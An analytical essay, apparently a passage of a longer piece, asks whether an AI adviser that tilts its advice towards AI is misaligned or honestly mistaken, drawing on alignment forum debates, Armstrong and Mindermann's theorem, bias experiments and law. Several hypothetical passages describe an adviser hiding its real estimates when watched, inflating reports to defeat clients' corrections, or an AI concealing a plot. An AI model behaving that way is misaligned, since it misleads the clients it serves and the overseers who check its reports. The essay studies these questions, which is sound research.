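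Under the stricter wording, an adviser with a second aim of promoting AI is misaligned unless its clients share that aim, even if it also sincerely tries to help them. The second aim need not be strong. If B served the firm whenever one option was clearly better but let a liking for AI settle the close calls, it would produce the record B has. Most of its answers would be right, its advice against AI would be reliable, and all its mistakes would be recommendations in favor of AI.

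To apply this wording, researchers would need to know whether B is trying to favour AI or does so unintentionally. Christiano gave no test for that. The capability-based definitions could provide one, but only if a correctable tilt is a sign of an aim.

In the same exchange, Christiano judged alignment situation by situation, saying that the combined human and oracle were not aligned in situations where the human would ask the questions that trigger the oracle. B could likewise be aligned when a firm asks about leasing an office and misaligned when it asks about AI. Elsewhere, Christiano has said that he more often thinks about whether a model is "malign", meaning that it tries to optimise for something despite knowing that the user would not like it. This standard is harder to meet than the Codex definition, because a model can be capable of doing better without knowing that the user would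 dislike what it is doing.

### Habits and unprompted skills

The Codex conditions may be too broad. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex on correct, self-contained functions, which raised the share of problems it solved at the first attempt from 28.8 to 37.7 per cent. They then drew 100 answers to each problem from the fine-tuned model and kept the one it gave the highest average probability. This raised the share to 44.5 per cent without further training. So on roughly one problem in 15, the model fell short of what it could do, and people who pose programming problems want correct answers. Read literally, the conditions make this a failure of intent, although the errors have no common direction and benefit nobody.

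People would fare no better under the Codex standard. In some of the experiments that Wilson and Brekke surveyed, a warning alone eliminated a bias. By that standard, the participants had been capable of fair judgements all along, so they had not been trying to judge fairly, but it seems more natural to say that they had a habit they hadn't noticed.

Shah and colleagues define a goal just as permissively. They discuss a program for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. By their definition, its goal might be to detect rulers. That description helps predict the program's mistakes, but we can't tell from it whether the program was trying to help.

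Codex had a tilt that is closer to B's. It used some software packages more often than others, and Chen and colleagues noted that this could give the developers of the favored packages an advantage. A user could probably change the choice with a line in the prompt. But the tilt may only reflect how often each package appears in public code.

It is also unclear how much help a model may receive before its success counts as a new ability. In the discussion of Barnes's post, a participant explained that better performance after fine-tuning would show misalignment only if the training had been "minimal", but admitted to having no precise definition of the word. If B's tilt disappeared after it trained on 1,000 corrected cases, B might have learned from those cases which firms should refuse. The test can also miss knowledge that a model has. According to another comment, a model might use knowledge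 in its plans that neither prompting nor fine-tuning could bring out in an answer, much as people have subconscious knowledge that they cannot report.

A defender of the motive view could narrow the test to account for ordinary habits. Suppose B's tilt persisted when clients asked for impartial advice, but disappeared when a prompt told B to take particular care and gave it no new information. B would then resemble the waiter whose sums are wrong until a customer threatens to call the manager. This would be better evidence of a motive than a tilt that disappeared as soon as clients asked for impartial advice, although habits can survive such requests too.

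### Later definitions

Work from 2025 and 2026 often uses the word "misalignment" without requiring that the model could have done better. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between software developers and AI agents, applies it to visible breakdowns that the developer has to correct. These include cases where the agent failed to infer what the developer meant, so Christiano's assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges would count as misaligned. Because the analysis depends on developers pushing back, it would not count biased advice that a client accepts.

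*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. By this definition, a tilt that the developer wanted would not be misalignment. The report distinguishes between a model that was given the wrong goal and one that drew the wrong lesson from its training. As an example of the former, it describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

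Hägele and colleagues divide the bias in a model's errors into two parts:

bias = (model's average departure from its training objective) + (training objective's departure from the intended one).

B's bias of 0.20 might consist of 0.05 from imperfect learning and 0.15 from an objective that rewarded too much enthusiasm for AI. Hägele and colleagues worry that the second part will dominate as models become more capable, because better learning removes only the first. Ngo and colleagues make a similar point about a biased reward model. But dividing the bias this way doesn't show whether B could have corrected itself, and the first part may be plain ignorance.

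The 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues comes closest to answering the objection about habits, because a model that could correct its tilt but had never noticed it would not seem to be causing harm knowingly. But the paper defines "knowingly" broadly enough to include "instinctive" biases, so the definition still covers many unnoticed habits.

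## The case that behaviour cannot separate motive from mistake

On a third view, people cannot find out what B is trying to do just by watching it, because a mistaken belief and an unwanted aim can produce exactly the same advice. The honest-mistake view and the motive view are opposite judgments of B, but both assume that B is trying to do something in particular and that people could find out what it is by watching closely enough.

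Suppose a task is worth delegating if the chance of success is at least 0.70, and one firm's true chance is 0.60. Adviser C mistakenly believes that every chance of success is 0.15 higher than it is. Adviser D estimates the chance correctly but adds a bonus of 0.15 to any plan that uses AI, which reflects an aim the firm does not share. Both advisers arrive at 0.75 and recommend delegation.

Asking the two advisers about more firms would not distinguish them. If a firm's true chance is *q*, both say yes whenever *q* + 0.15 ≥ 0.70, so they agree about every firm and are wrong about all those with a chance between 0.55 and 0.70. If *d* is an adviser's overestimate and *b* its bonus, any adviser with *d* + *b* = 0.15 gives the same advice. One might overestimate by 0.05 and add a bonus of 0.10. Another might overestimate by 0.30 and dislike AI enough to subtract 0.15, and it would still recommend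 AI too often.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes what people do and infers what they want. Researchers usually assume that the people choose well, apart from random slips. Because people also make systematic errors, the machine really has to infer two things at once. One is a reward function, *R*, which scores each possible action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The other is a planner, *p*, which turns those wants into a policy, π, a rule for what the person does in every situation:

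*p*(*R*) = π.

The planner contains all the person's good sense and biases, including false beliefs. In these terms, C has a faulty planner and D has an unwanted term in its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people, but their mathematics does not depend on the agent being human.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. B's record of 80 right answers and 20 wrong yeses is therefore compatible with a wish to serve each firm, a wish to sell AI, or a wish to bankrupt every firm, if B is very bad at it.

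More data would not remove the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. Such an observer can predict what the agent would do in every situation, including ones that never arise, but still cannot tell what it wants.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no planner and reward function that fit the policy can together be much simpler than the policy itself.

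Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three pairs from the policy, again with very little extra code. Applied to an adviser, they are:

| What the adviser wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every answer scores 0 | It ignores the scores and follows its policy |
| The answers it actually gives: these score 1 and all others 0 | It picks the answer with the highest score |
| To avoid the answers it actually gives: these score −1 and all others 0 | It picks the answer with the lowest score |

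These pairs are about as simple as any that fit, but nobody would accept them as an account of B's motives. For example, if B wanted to give exactly the answers it gives, its 20 wrong yeses would all count as successes.

A sensible pairing of an adviser's wants with a planner has a mirror image, in which the wants are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever the adviser wants. The two reversals cancel, so the policy stays the same. An adviser that tries to help and plans fairly well is therefore almost exactly as simple to describe as one that tries to do harm and gets everything backwards.

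The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair was the single symbol "0" and every other pair took pages to write, and simplicity would then pick the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a score take little code. They acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not single out the sensible pair either.

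They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is more complex than the silly ones. To describe a person's irrationality fully, we would have to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. This part of the argument may not apply to AI. If an adviser's only fault were a constant overestimate of 0.15, a sensible description of it could be quite short. But it would at best tie with the silly pairs, which are already close to the minimum complexity.

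Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

### Telling C from D

With a few assumptions, C and D become much easier to tell apart. A researcher could ask each adviser to estimate the chance of success, separately from its recommendation. C should answer 0.75 and D 0.60. This works only if an adviser reports the number it acts on. D might report 0.75 to make its recommendation look consistent, and a language model might produce its estimate through a process unrelated to how it chose its advice.

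The researcher could also show both advisers the results of 1,000 similar delegations, of which 600 succeeded. Suppose C gives its original belief the same weight as 100 observed cases. Its new estimate is (75 + 600)/1,100, or about 0.61, so it changes its answer to no. D learns nothing new, so it still adds its bonus to 0.60 and says yes. The test separates them only if C treats the cases as relevant to this firm and does not give its original belief too much weight. If C gave that belief the weight of more than 2,000 cases, its estimate would stay above 0.70 and it would still say yes, as D does.

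Changing the stakes might also distinguish C from D. Suppose the firm gains €30,000 if the delegation succeeds and loses €70,000 if it fails, which is why the chance of success has to reach 0.70. C expects a gain of 0.75 × €30,000 − 0.25 × €70,000 = €5,000. D expects a loss of €10,000 but adds a bonus of €15,000, so it also values delegation at €5,000. If the stakes are ten times larger, C expects a gain of €50,000 and recommends delegating. D expects a loss of €100,000, adds €15,000 and recommends against it. This assumes that D's bonus is fixed. If its liking for AI grew in proportion to the stakes, D would still agree with C.

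| Observation | C | D | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately stated probability | 0.75 | 0.60 | Each adviser reports the estimate it acts on |
| 600 successes in 1,000 similar cases | No | Yes | C learns from the cases |
| Stakes ten times as high | Yes | No | D's bonus is a fixed sum |

None of these assumptions is far-fetched, and if several tests gave the same answer, it would be unreasonable to call the question unsettled. But the tests do not refute the theorem, because each one depends on the researcher ruling out some planners in advance, such as one that lies about probabilities or never learns.

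In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob win, and he is unlikely to hold it, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. Since opposite aims can lead to the same move, researchers could also look inside the adviser.

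Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might see which of two versions she uses. In one, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are better than even. In the other, she estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are worse than even. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, reading the procedure helps only if its labels mean what they appear to mean. The same difficulty would arise with D. A researcher who found the number 0.75 inside D, just before it recommended delegation, could easily mistake that number for a forecast, when it is a forecast of 0.60 plus a bonus of 0.15.

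### Being wrong about what the client wants

In the discussion of Christiano's post, Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who favours mathematical guarantees of safety, raised a related objection to the definition of intent alignment. She imagined a machine that uses inverse reinforcement learning but starts from poor assumptions about human behaviour, and so infers an entirely wrong reward function. In one sense, the machine is still trying to do what its user wants. Kosoy asked where "being wrong about what the user wants" ends and pursuing something unrelated begins. She thought the answer depended on how people interpret the algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself.

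Kosoy also described an extreme case in which an AI has a symbol that stands, by definition, for whatever the user truly wants, and tries to maximise that. Anything terrible it does is then an innocent mistake about what the symbol refers to. Unless its designers build in specific assumptions about what people want, she wrote, such an agent "can be anything at all".

D could use the same defence. Perhaps it has no preference for AI but believes that every firm enjoys using AI enough to justify a bonus of 0.15. Its advice would then be an honest mistake, like that of Christiano's assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. All three tests would still distinguish D from C, because they detect the bonus but not whose preference it represents. To find out, a researcher would have to tell D that this firm cares only about the money. If D then dropped the bonus, it had probably misunderstood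 the firm, but if it believed the statement and kept the bonus, the preference would seem to be its own.

Mistakes about what people want may be easy to make. *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes theoretical work in which a tiny error in just the wrong part of a model of human behaviour badly distorts the reward a machine infers. Under some added assumptions, a better model of the human guarantees a better estimate of the reward, though the speaker suspects those assumptions are wrong too.

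An adviser can also create the evidence that misleads it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and naively conclude from the resulting purchases that people really like the products. If firms delegated because D told them to, D might take their decisions as proof that firms like delegating.

Shah agreed with Kosoy that the verdict depends on interpretation, though he added that the interpreter need not be human. He would not have called the machine she described intent-aligned, but he could see that the boundary was fuzzy. He thought the answer would usually be fairly clear to someone with all the information about the situation. He also accepted that a single action cannot reveal an agent's intent, and suggested that what it would do in other situations might matter. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits this reply, because their observer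 knows what the agent would do in every situation and still cannot decide. For Shah to be right, "all the information" has to include something besides behaviour, or the observer has to make some assumptions.

Kosoy also worried that a well-meaning AI could mistakenly pursue a sophisticated and catastrophic plan. In her example, a hostile AI convinces a well-meaning one that it is in a simulation. Shah replied that the well-meaning AI would be hard to call intent-aligned if it took an irreversible action that it could predict its user would forbid. Kosoy answered that it might not be able to predict this, because the user would agree in the simulated world it believes in. C's error is similar, but on a smaller scale. C overestimates the chance of success, so it also overestimates how pleased the firm will be with its advice and has no warning that the firm would object.

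Shah had treated Wei Dai's case of the careless imitation and the oracle as a failure of competence. In another exchange, Dai pressed Christiano on the same boundary. Dai thought that some errors about a user's values must be bad enough that nobody would say the AI was trying to do what the user wants, but he did not know which. Christiano had no formal definition and said there might not be a sharp line between success and failure, but he gave a clear case on each side. He considered an AI mistaken if it fails to notice a moral problem with its own actions, and misaligned if it secretly plots to kill everyone, because it keeps the plot secret knowing that people would object.

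Concealment is useful evidence because an adviser that is sincerely mistaken has nothing to hide. If D reported a chance of 0.60 when it thought no client would see the answer and 0.75 when it thought one would, an error like C's could not easily explain the difference. A biased adviser that concealed nothing would be harder to classify, because it might have no unwanted aim, or might have one and see no reason to hide it.

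### Systems without a single motive

Dai devised the case of the imitation and the oracle to show that motivation and competence do not separate cleanly. If engineers built a perfect imitation of a helpful person, they would have solved the problem of motivation but would have no general way to make the imitation more competent. Connecting it to a superintelligent oracle would add competence, but the oracle could work against the person the system was meant to serve.

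Dai then asked about researchers who work out in advance which questions are safe to put to the oracle. If asking a careless question is only a failure of competence, their work makes the system more competent but no better aligned, even though they do it to stop part of the system from turning against its principal. Dai found this very counterintuitive. Shah accepted the implication for the imitation, which he considered aligned all along, but he thought the combined system had no single motivation because it consisted of several agents.

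Christiano disagreed that having several agents was the obstacle. He said a group whose members have settled on an efficient compromise can be trying to do one thing, just as an individual can. He thought coherence mattered instead, because the idea of a single motive may not fit a system that is trying to do many things. He thought this could be true even of AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the goal of maximising reward, which can put effort into other things even when it seems to "know" that they will bring no reward. Shah largely came to agree. He concluded that people can say the imitation and oracle together are not intent-aligned, even though they cannot say what the combined system is trying to do.

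A tilted adviser could be incoherent in the same way. Suppose adviser E adds a bonus of 0.30 for AI when a firm mentions costs and no bonus when it mentions quality. If half the firms mention costs and half mention quality, E's average bonus is 0.15, the same as D's, but no firm receives advice with that bonus. "E is trying to promote AI" would poorly describe the conversations about quality, and "E is trying to serve the firm" would poorly describe those about costs. On Shah's revised view, E is not intent-aligned, but it doesn't follow that E is trying to promote AI.

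Shah also had a more basic doubt. In his exchange with Dai, he wrote that some AI systems are too weak for talk of their "motivation" to make sense, and that these included "probably all deep-learning-based systems". Language models are deep-learning systems, so if this were still true, it would make no sense to defend their motives on the honest-mistake view or condemn them on the motive view. But his doubt rested on how weak those systems were, and current models can carry out long tasks and explain their choices. By 2022, Shah and his co-authors were ascribing goals to neural networks.

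### Motives as predictions

They could do so because they adopted Dennett's intentional stance, which also offers a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. On this approach, people can say that an adviser favours AI if that description predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. They do not first have to find the one true combination of planner and reward. When C and D have only said yes to a firm with a chance of 0.60, there is no reason to describe them differently. When D still says yes after seeing the 1,000 outcomes, people could have predicted that answer from "D favours AI" but not from "D is too optimistic".

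This standard rules out most of the silly pairs. The theory that D wants to give exactly the answers it gives will fit any record, but it doesn't predict what D will tell the next firm. It looks as good as a sensible theory only to an observer who already knows D's whole policy, which is the kind of observer Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Researchers who have only a few thousand answers need a theory that predicts the rest.

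The mirror image of a sensible pair is harder to dismiss because it makes exactly the same predictions. Someone who takes the intentional stance rejects it by assuming from the start that the agent is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann say that normative assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, so this reply accepts their result and relies on an assumption that most people already make. The assumption is reasonable in this case, since hardly anyone would believe that B was trying to ruin its clients and gave 80 of them the right answer by accident.

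Assuming rationality is riskier when the choice is between C and D. An observer who assumes that an adviser forecasts well will tend to attribute its tilt to preference, while one who assumes it means well will tend to attribute the same tilt to error. Armstrong and Mindermann criticise economists who rely too heavily on assuming rational choice to infer preferences, because failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that someone wanted to fail. The Codex definition, which counts an avoidable failure as misalignment, is open to a similar criticism.

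In some cases, describing an adviser as badly motivated and describing it as honestly mistaken might predict its answers equally well, whatever anyone asked it. Dennett accepted that no deeper fact would then decide between the two descriptions. On his view, there would be no answer to whether such an adviser was intent-aligned. Others would say that it has a real motive that its behaviour does not reveal.

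A developer might still have a practical reason to ask whether a tilt comes from mistake or motive, because retraining the adviser to forecast accurately would remove a tilt like C's but not one like D's. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns a fixed policy, and retraining produces a new one, so comparing the two could provide evidence that the original adviser's answers did not. The developer would have to assume, however, that retraining changed the adviser's forecasts but not its aims.

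## The case that one-sided errors matter whatever they are called

A firm that delegates a task on B's bad advice loses the same amount whether B made an honest mistake or wanted to promote AI. People who hold a fourth view therefore think that settling whether B is intent-aligned wouldn't show how serious its one-sided errors are, so they can leave that question open.

### Urgent problems outside alignment

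Wei Dai made the general objection in reply to Shah's case for separating motivation from competence. He thought the separation could help researchers break a large problem into parts, but he objected that it classed some problems he considered crucial and urgent as matters of competence, which implied that they mattered less. His examples were helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Dai felt that even using Christiano's definition meant implicitly accepting Christiano's priorities.

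Christiano agreed that a definition should not settle priorities, but he still wanted the narrow category. The problems seemed to him different in kind, so he wanted to discuss them and try to solve them separately, then compare their importance, on which people could reasonably disagree. He did not think it obvious that alignment should come ahead of the problems Dai had listed. He also argued that if "alignment" covers everything that helps AI produce good outcomes, including better predictions, it no longer differs from capability.

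That is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't support the belief that the problems the definition excludes are small. Shah held something like that belief. He was willing to drop the link between motivation and urgency from the definition, but he still expected the most urgent part of the problem to lie in motivation. He argued that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai asked how an AI could tell which actions were high-impact before it knew what people valued.

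Shah's safeguard would not prevent one-sided errors even if an AI could answer Dai's question. Advising one firm to hand its invoicing to AI is not a high-impact action, and the firm could probably reverse the decision the following year. B could check every recommendation against the safeguard and never violate it, while its clients as a group delegated far too much.

Dai also listed ways "aligned" AIs might corrupt human values without meaning to. They might give people power too fast for their moral development to keep up. They might also, while sincerely trying to help, come up with philosophical arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Christiano replied that anyone who thinks such a risk is very large should have a positive argument for its size. This is a fair demand, and part of the argument for a systematically biased adviser is arithmetic.

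### Small errors in large numbers

Suppose a million firms consult adviser A and another million consult B, with the same error rates as before and mistakes that are independent from firm to firm. A's wrong yeses and wrong noes would nearly cancel, typically leaving a surplus or shortfall of about √(0.20 × 1,000,000), or roughly 450 delegations. B would produce a surplus of about 200,000 delegations, give or take 400.

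To see why in general, write the error in each answer as *b* + *u*. The bias *b* is the same for every answer, and the scatter *u* averages zero, has variance *s*² and is independent from one answer to the next. The average of *N* answers then has the error *b* plus the average of the *u*'s. Independent scatter partly cancels, so the variance of its average is only *s*²/*N*, and

expected squared error of the average = *b*² + *s*²/*N*.

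The formula applies both to a client who averages the opinions of *N* advisers and to *N* clients who each follow one answer. In the second case, the average error is the surplus of delegations per client. The table uses A's and B's figures.

| Answers averaged | No shared bias, like A | Shared bias of 0.20, like B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.0416 |

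B's column never falls below 0.04, however many answers there are.

Shah's claim that incompetence probably leads to small problems is therefore more plausible for A than for B, though it could still be true of B. If each surplus delegation cost €1,000, the million firms would lose €200 million, a large sum but a far smaller harm than human extinction, which Shah had in mind. To show that the tilt is a problem on that scale, one also has to argue that excess delegation causes more excess delegation or that people cannot undo it.

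The worst case is everybody consulting the same model, because different developers' models would probably have different tilts, some of which would offset one another. Suppose all models share a tilt of 5 surplus recommendations per 100 firms, and each model also has its own tilt, which varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10. If every firm uses one model, the typical overall tilt is √(5² + 10²), or about 11 per 100. If firms divide themselves equally among ten models, it is √(5² + 10²/10), or about 6. With very many models, it approaches the shared tilt of 5.

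Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, point out that hundreds of millions of people have already adopted just a few models. They also describe a loop that could make a bias grow, in which biased answers influence people's decisions, and the results of those decisions enter the text and feedback that developers use to train the next model. For example, if each new model picked up a tilt of 10 per 100 from other sources and inherited half of its predecessor's tilt, the tilt would be 10 in the first model, 15 in the second and 17.5 in the third, and would approach 20. The paper is mainly about prejudice and errors of reasoning, and its evidence for the loop comes from studies of the parts rather than a measurement of the whole.

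### Do people follow biased advice?

These totals assume that clients do as the adviser recommends. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how closely people follow a biased recommender, although they used a simulated hiring tool and the bias was racial. The 528 participants completed 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. The researchers chose work histories of similar quality and used names and memberships of student and ethnic associations to indicate race.

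Each participant was to see one scenario with no recommendations, one in which the tool recommended a White and a non-White candidate, and two in which it favoured one racial group. For the moderate bias, the researchers measured how often real language models preferred White candidates and used either those rates or their reverse. For example, when White and Black candidates were competing for high-status jobs, the tool favoured the White candidates in either 83.5 or 16.5 per cent of cases. Under the severe bias, it recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other.

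Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. When the tool favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90 per cent of the time, and it made little difference which group. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, participants resisted when the bias was extreme, but they can't have resisted much, because Wilson and colleagues report that choices closely matched the recommendations whatever the size of the bias. In some circumstances, the tool influenced even people who thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant.

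In Oberman's model, ε is the probability that a person follows advice. If a tool that always recommends one group raises the rate at which people choose that group from 50 to 90 per cent, then ε is 0.8, since 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 90. At that value of ε, replacing A with B adds 16 delegations per 100 firms.

This figure is probably too high for delegation, because it uses the largest effect in the experiment. The candidates were also about equally good, so a participant lost nothing by agreeing with the tool. The interviews were hypothetical, and a manager about to hand a department's work to AI has much more reason to check. But participants saw several recommendations side by side, so they could notice that the tool kept choosing the same group, which a firm that asks B only one question cannot do.

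Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before judging the résumés. Taking the test made them select candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes 13 per cent more often. A reminder about bias can evidently help, though this one was about the participants' own biases, not the tool's.

### Whether honest advisers would stop the drift

The tilt would cause lasting, large-scale harm only if people also failed to notice and correct it. Researchers disagree about whether they would. In a discussion of the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the problem would not be existential if developers could align an AI with the individual person it served. He conceded that aligning all AIs with something like a non-profit's mission would lead to trouble, but he expected people to keep explicit control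 of organisations, and some of those people to have AI representatives. He expected people to ask their AIs where a proposed arrangement of government would lead, and to choose a different one if the answer was that humans would lose all their power. He didn't think this required much coordination, because shareholders, board members and politicians already want to keep their own power. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, grants that AIs aligned to one person or organisation will at some point start working on the problem for them.

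A defender of the paper answered that an intent-aligned system might still offer people attractive but risky ways to delegate. It could truthfully tell them that it can build a successor that has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned but will make them win if it is aligned. People who fear losing to a rival may well accept. The defender also imagined two competing teams of humans and AIs. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other adds the condition that its humans must stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would survive, but without its humans in power. Greenblatt thought the condition would put the second team at very little disadvantage, because its AI could seek power just as effectively and still let the humans decide how to use that power in the long run.

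Other doubts concern whether good advice is enough. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, observed that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists in the world, who would have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela. He either didn't ask, didn't listen, or had other priorities. Kulveit expects companies and states to have AI representatives too, and to spend more on them than most citizens can. A corporation's AIs could also share information and plans easily, while the AIs of millions of people with different aims would find it harder to act together. He concludes that citizens would need something like a state that is itself aligned with empowering them.

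A tilted adviser undermines Greenblatt's argument before anyone decides whether to listen to the advice. He assumes that an AI asked where an arrangement will lead can give a roughly correct answer. He says the AIs have to be "wise" as well as aligned, and this kind of wisdom is a matter of competence. He also wrote that people would get useful advice unless their AIs were straightforwardly misaligned, for instance because they gave bad advice intentionally or did not try. B may do neither, yet its advice is least reliable on the subject people would need to consult it about.

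The offer of a successor shows how this could happen. Suppose the adviser overestimates every chance of success by 15 percentage points, as adviser C did, so that it says 90 per cent when the true figure is 75. Someone who would have refused at 75 per cent accepts at 90. After five such handovers in a row, that person would believe there was a 59 per cent chance that all had gone well (0.9⁵), when the real chance was 24 per cent (0.75⁵).

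Asking B again may not reveal the error. B wrongly says yes to 20 of the 50 firms that should not delegate. If those 20 firms consulted a second adviser that made mistakes at the same rate but independently, only 40 per cent of them, or 8 firms, would get a wrong yes from both. If they asked B again and it gave the same answers, all 20 would get a second wrong yes. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, recommends that governments require AI developers to let third parties fine-tune and align their models. This could help by letting clients choose between advisers with different training, but advisers built on the same underlying model might all keep any tilt that model had.

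*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more sceptical of the scenario. It argues that the most convincing versions either depend on misalignment or end with a few humans holding power. It leaves some room for a version with an intermediate level of misalignment and no power-seeking AI, which it calls distinct and interesting. A widespread tilt towards delegation might fit that description. If the tilt counts as misalignment, it supports the claim that the scenario needs misalignment, and if it counts as incompetence, it is a possible counterexample, but the firms delegate just as much either way.

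People who plan to hand important work to AI also ask for more than good motives. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses letting AIs do nearly all the work of managing AI risk. It requires that the AIs are not scheming and that they are sufficiently aligned and effective at key tasks, including making good strategic decisions.

### Loyalty and care in the law

Courts have long dealt with a similar division among human agents. In common-law countries, an agent generally owes the client a duty of loyalty, which means acting for the client's benefit and not for the agent's own or someone else's. The agent also owes a duty of care, which means using the skill and diligence normal for that position. Not every adviser owes both. The Canadian fund advisers, for example, had no legal duty to put their clients first.

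The duties of loyalty and care lead to different remedies. A disloyal agent may have to hand over any profit, even if the client lost nothing, while careless agents usually pay for the loss they caused. But good intentions are no defence to a claim of carelessness, so a well-meaning surgeon who operates on the wrong knee still owes damages. Lawyers can therefore distinguish competence from loyalty without treating incompetence as minor, much as Christiano proposed for alignment.

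A person can breach a legal duty of loyalty without a bad motive. In the English case *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor used information he had obtained while acting for a family trust to buy shares in a company. He behaved honestly and the trust also gained, but the House of Lords still made him give up his profit, less an allowance for his work. Courts apply this strict rule partly because motives are hard to prove. A similar rule for AI advisers might restrict a company that sells AI services from also supplying advice on whether to buy them, without anyone having to prove what the adviser was trying to do.

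Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, go further and would avoid asking about an AI's intentions at all. Many laws make liability depend on what a person intended. Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI agents do not have intentions the way humans do, so such laws might leave nobody liable when a company causes harm through an AI program. They recommend holding the people who design, deploy and use the program to objective standards that courts already use elsewhere, such as reasonable care. In B's case, a court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care to test for a tilt and reduce it.

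Other lawyers would keep the concept of intent. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that an AI's autonomy stops being a puzzle once people understand legal intent by its function. As the law firm Jones Walker summarises their argument, courts have never had to look inside a defendant's mind; they infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. This approach would let a court treat persistent one-sided errors as intended, but the court would still need a rule for deciding when a pattern of errors shows intent, which an objective standard would not require.

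B's clients could still have trouble proving their individual claims. In an ordinary civil case, a claimant has to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the loss. A firm that knows only that B told it to delegate has a 20 in 70 chance, or 29 per cent, of having received a wrong recommendation. All 70 firms could fail on that evidence, even though B misled 20 of them.

Regulators can act on the whole record instead. Marin-Llobet and colleagues suggest taxing developers according to the size of a model's bias and its sales or use, a rough measure of how many people it affects. They also suggest that developers share liability with users, and bear a larger share if they failed to disclose a bias that made the model risky to use. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers behind the hiring experiment, similarly says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems'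 hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that the responsibility is not all on users, because the scientists who build these systems know the risks.

### What motive still predicts

A critic can accept all of these figures and still ask about motive, because a record of past errors covers only the situations in which B has already given advice. Two advisers with the same measured bias can respond very differently when clients try to correct for it. Suppose clients learn that their adviser's estimates are 0.15 too high and begin to subtract that amount. An honestly mistaken adviser still reports 0.75 for a task whose true chance of success is 0.60, so the client arrives at 0.60. An adviser that wants to promote AI and finds out about the correction can report 0.90 for the same task. The client then arrives at 0.75 and delegates anyway.

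Motive also affects which remedy to try first. Better forecasts would correct adviser C's tilt but not D's. Removing a reward for sales might help with D but do little for C, just as a commission ban would have changed little for the sincere fund advisers. An adviser trying to help would presumably want to correct a tilt once it knew about it.

These are good reasons to investigate why an adviser is tilted, but the surplus delegations are just as harmful in the meantime. An adviser's willingness to correct itself is of little use until somebody finds the tilt, and B's clients can't easily find it from one answer each. A developer can compare thousands of recommendations with the correct answers without knowing anything about B's motives. If the errors lean one way, it could warn clients immediately and then test whether B's beliefs or its aims need correcting.

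## Whether language models favour AI in their advice

Researchers could test whether real language models have a tilt like B's by asking them about many decisions to delegate, establishing which tasks should have gone to AI, and counting the mistakes in each direction. Published experiments mostly measure something close to this, such as how often models recommend AI as a career or an investment, how much they estimate AI jobs pay, whether they bet on a person or an algorithm, and whether they choose writing by people or by AI. Most results lean towards AI. But the experiment closest to delegation found a much smaller tilt in recent models than in older ones, and in some experiments models favoured people.

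### AI at the top of the list

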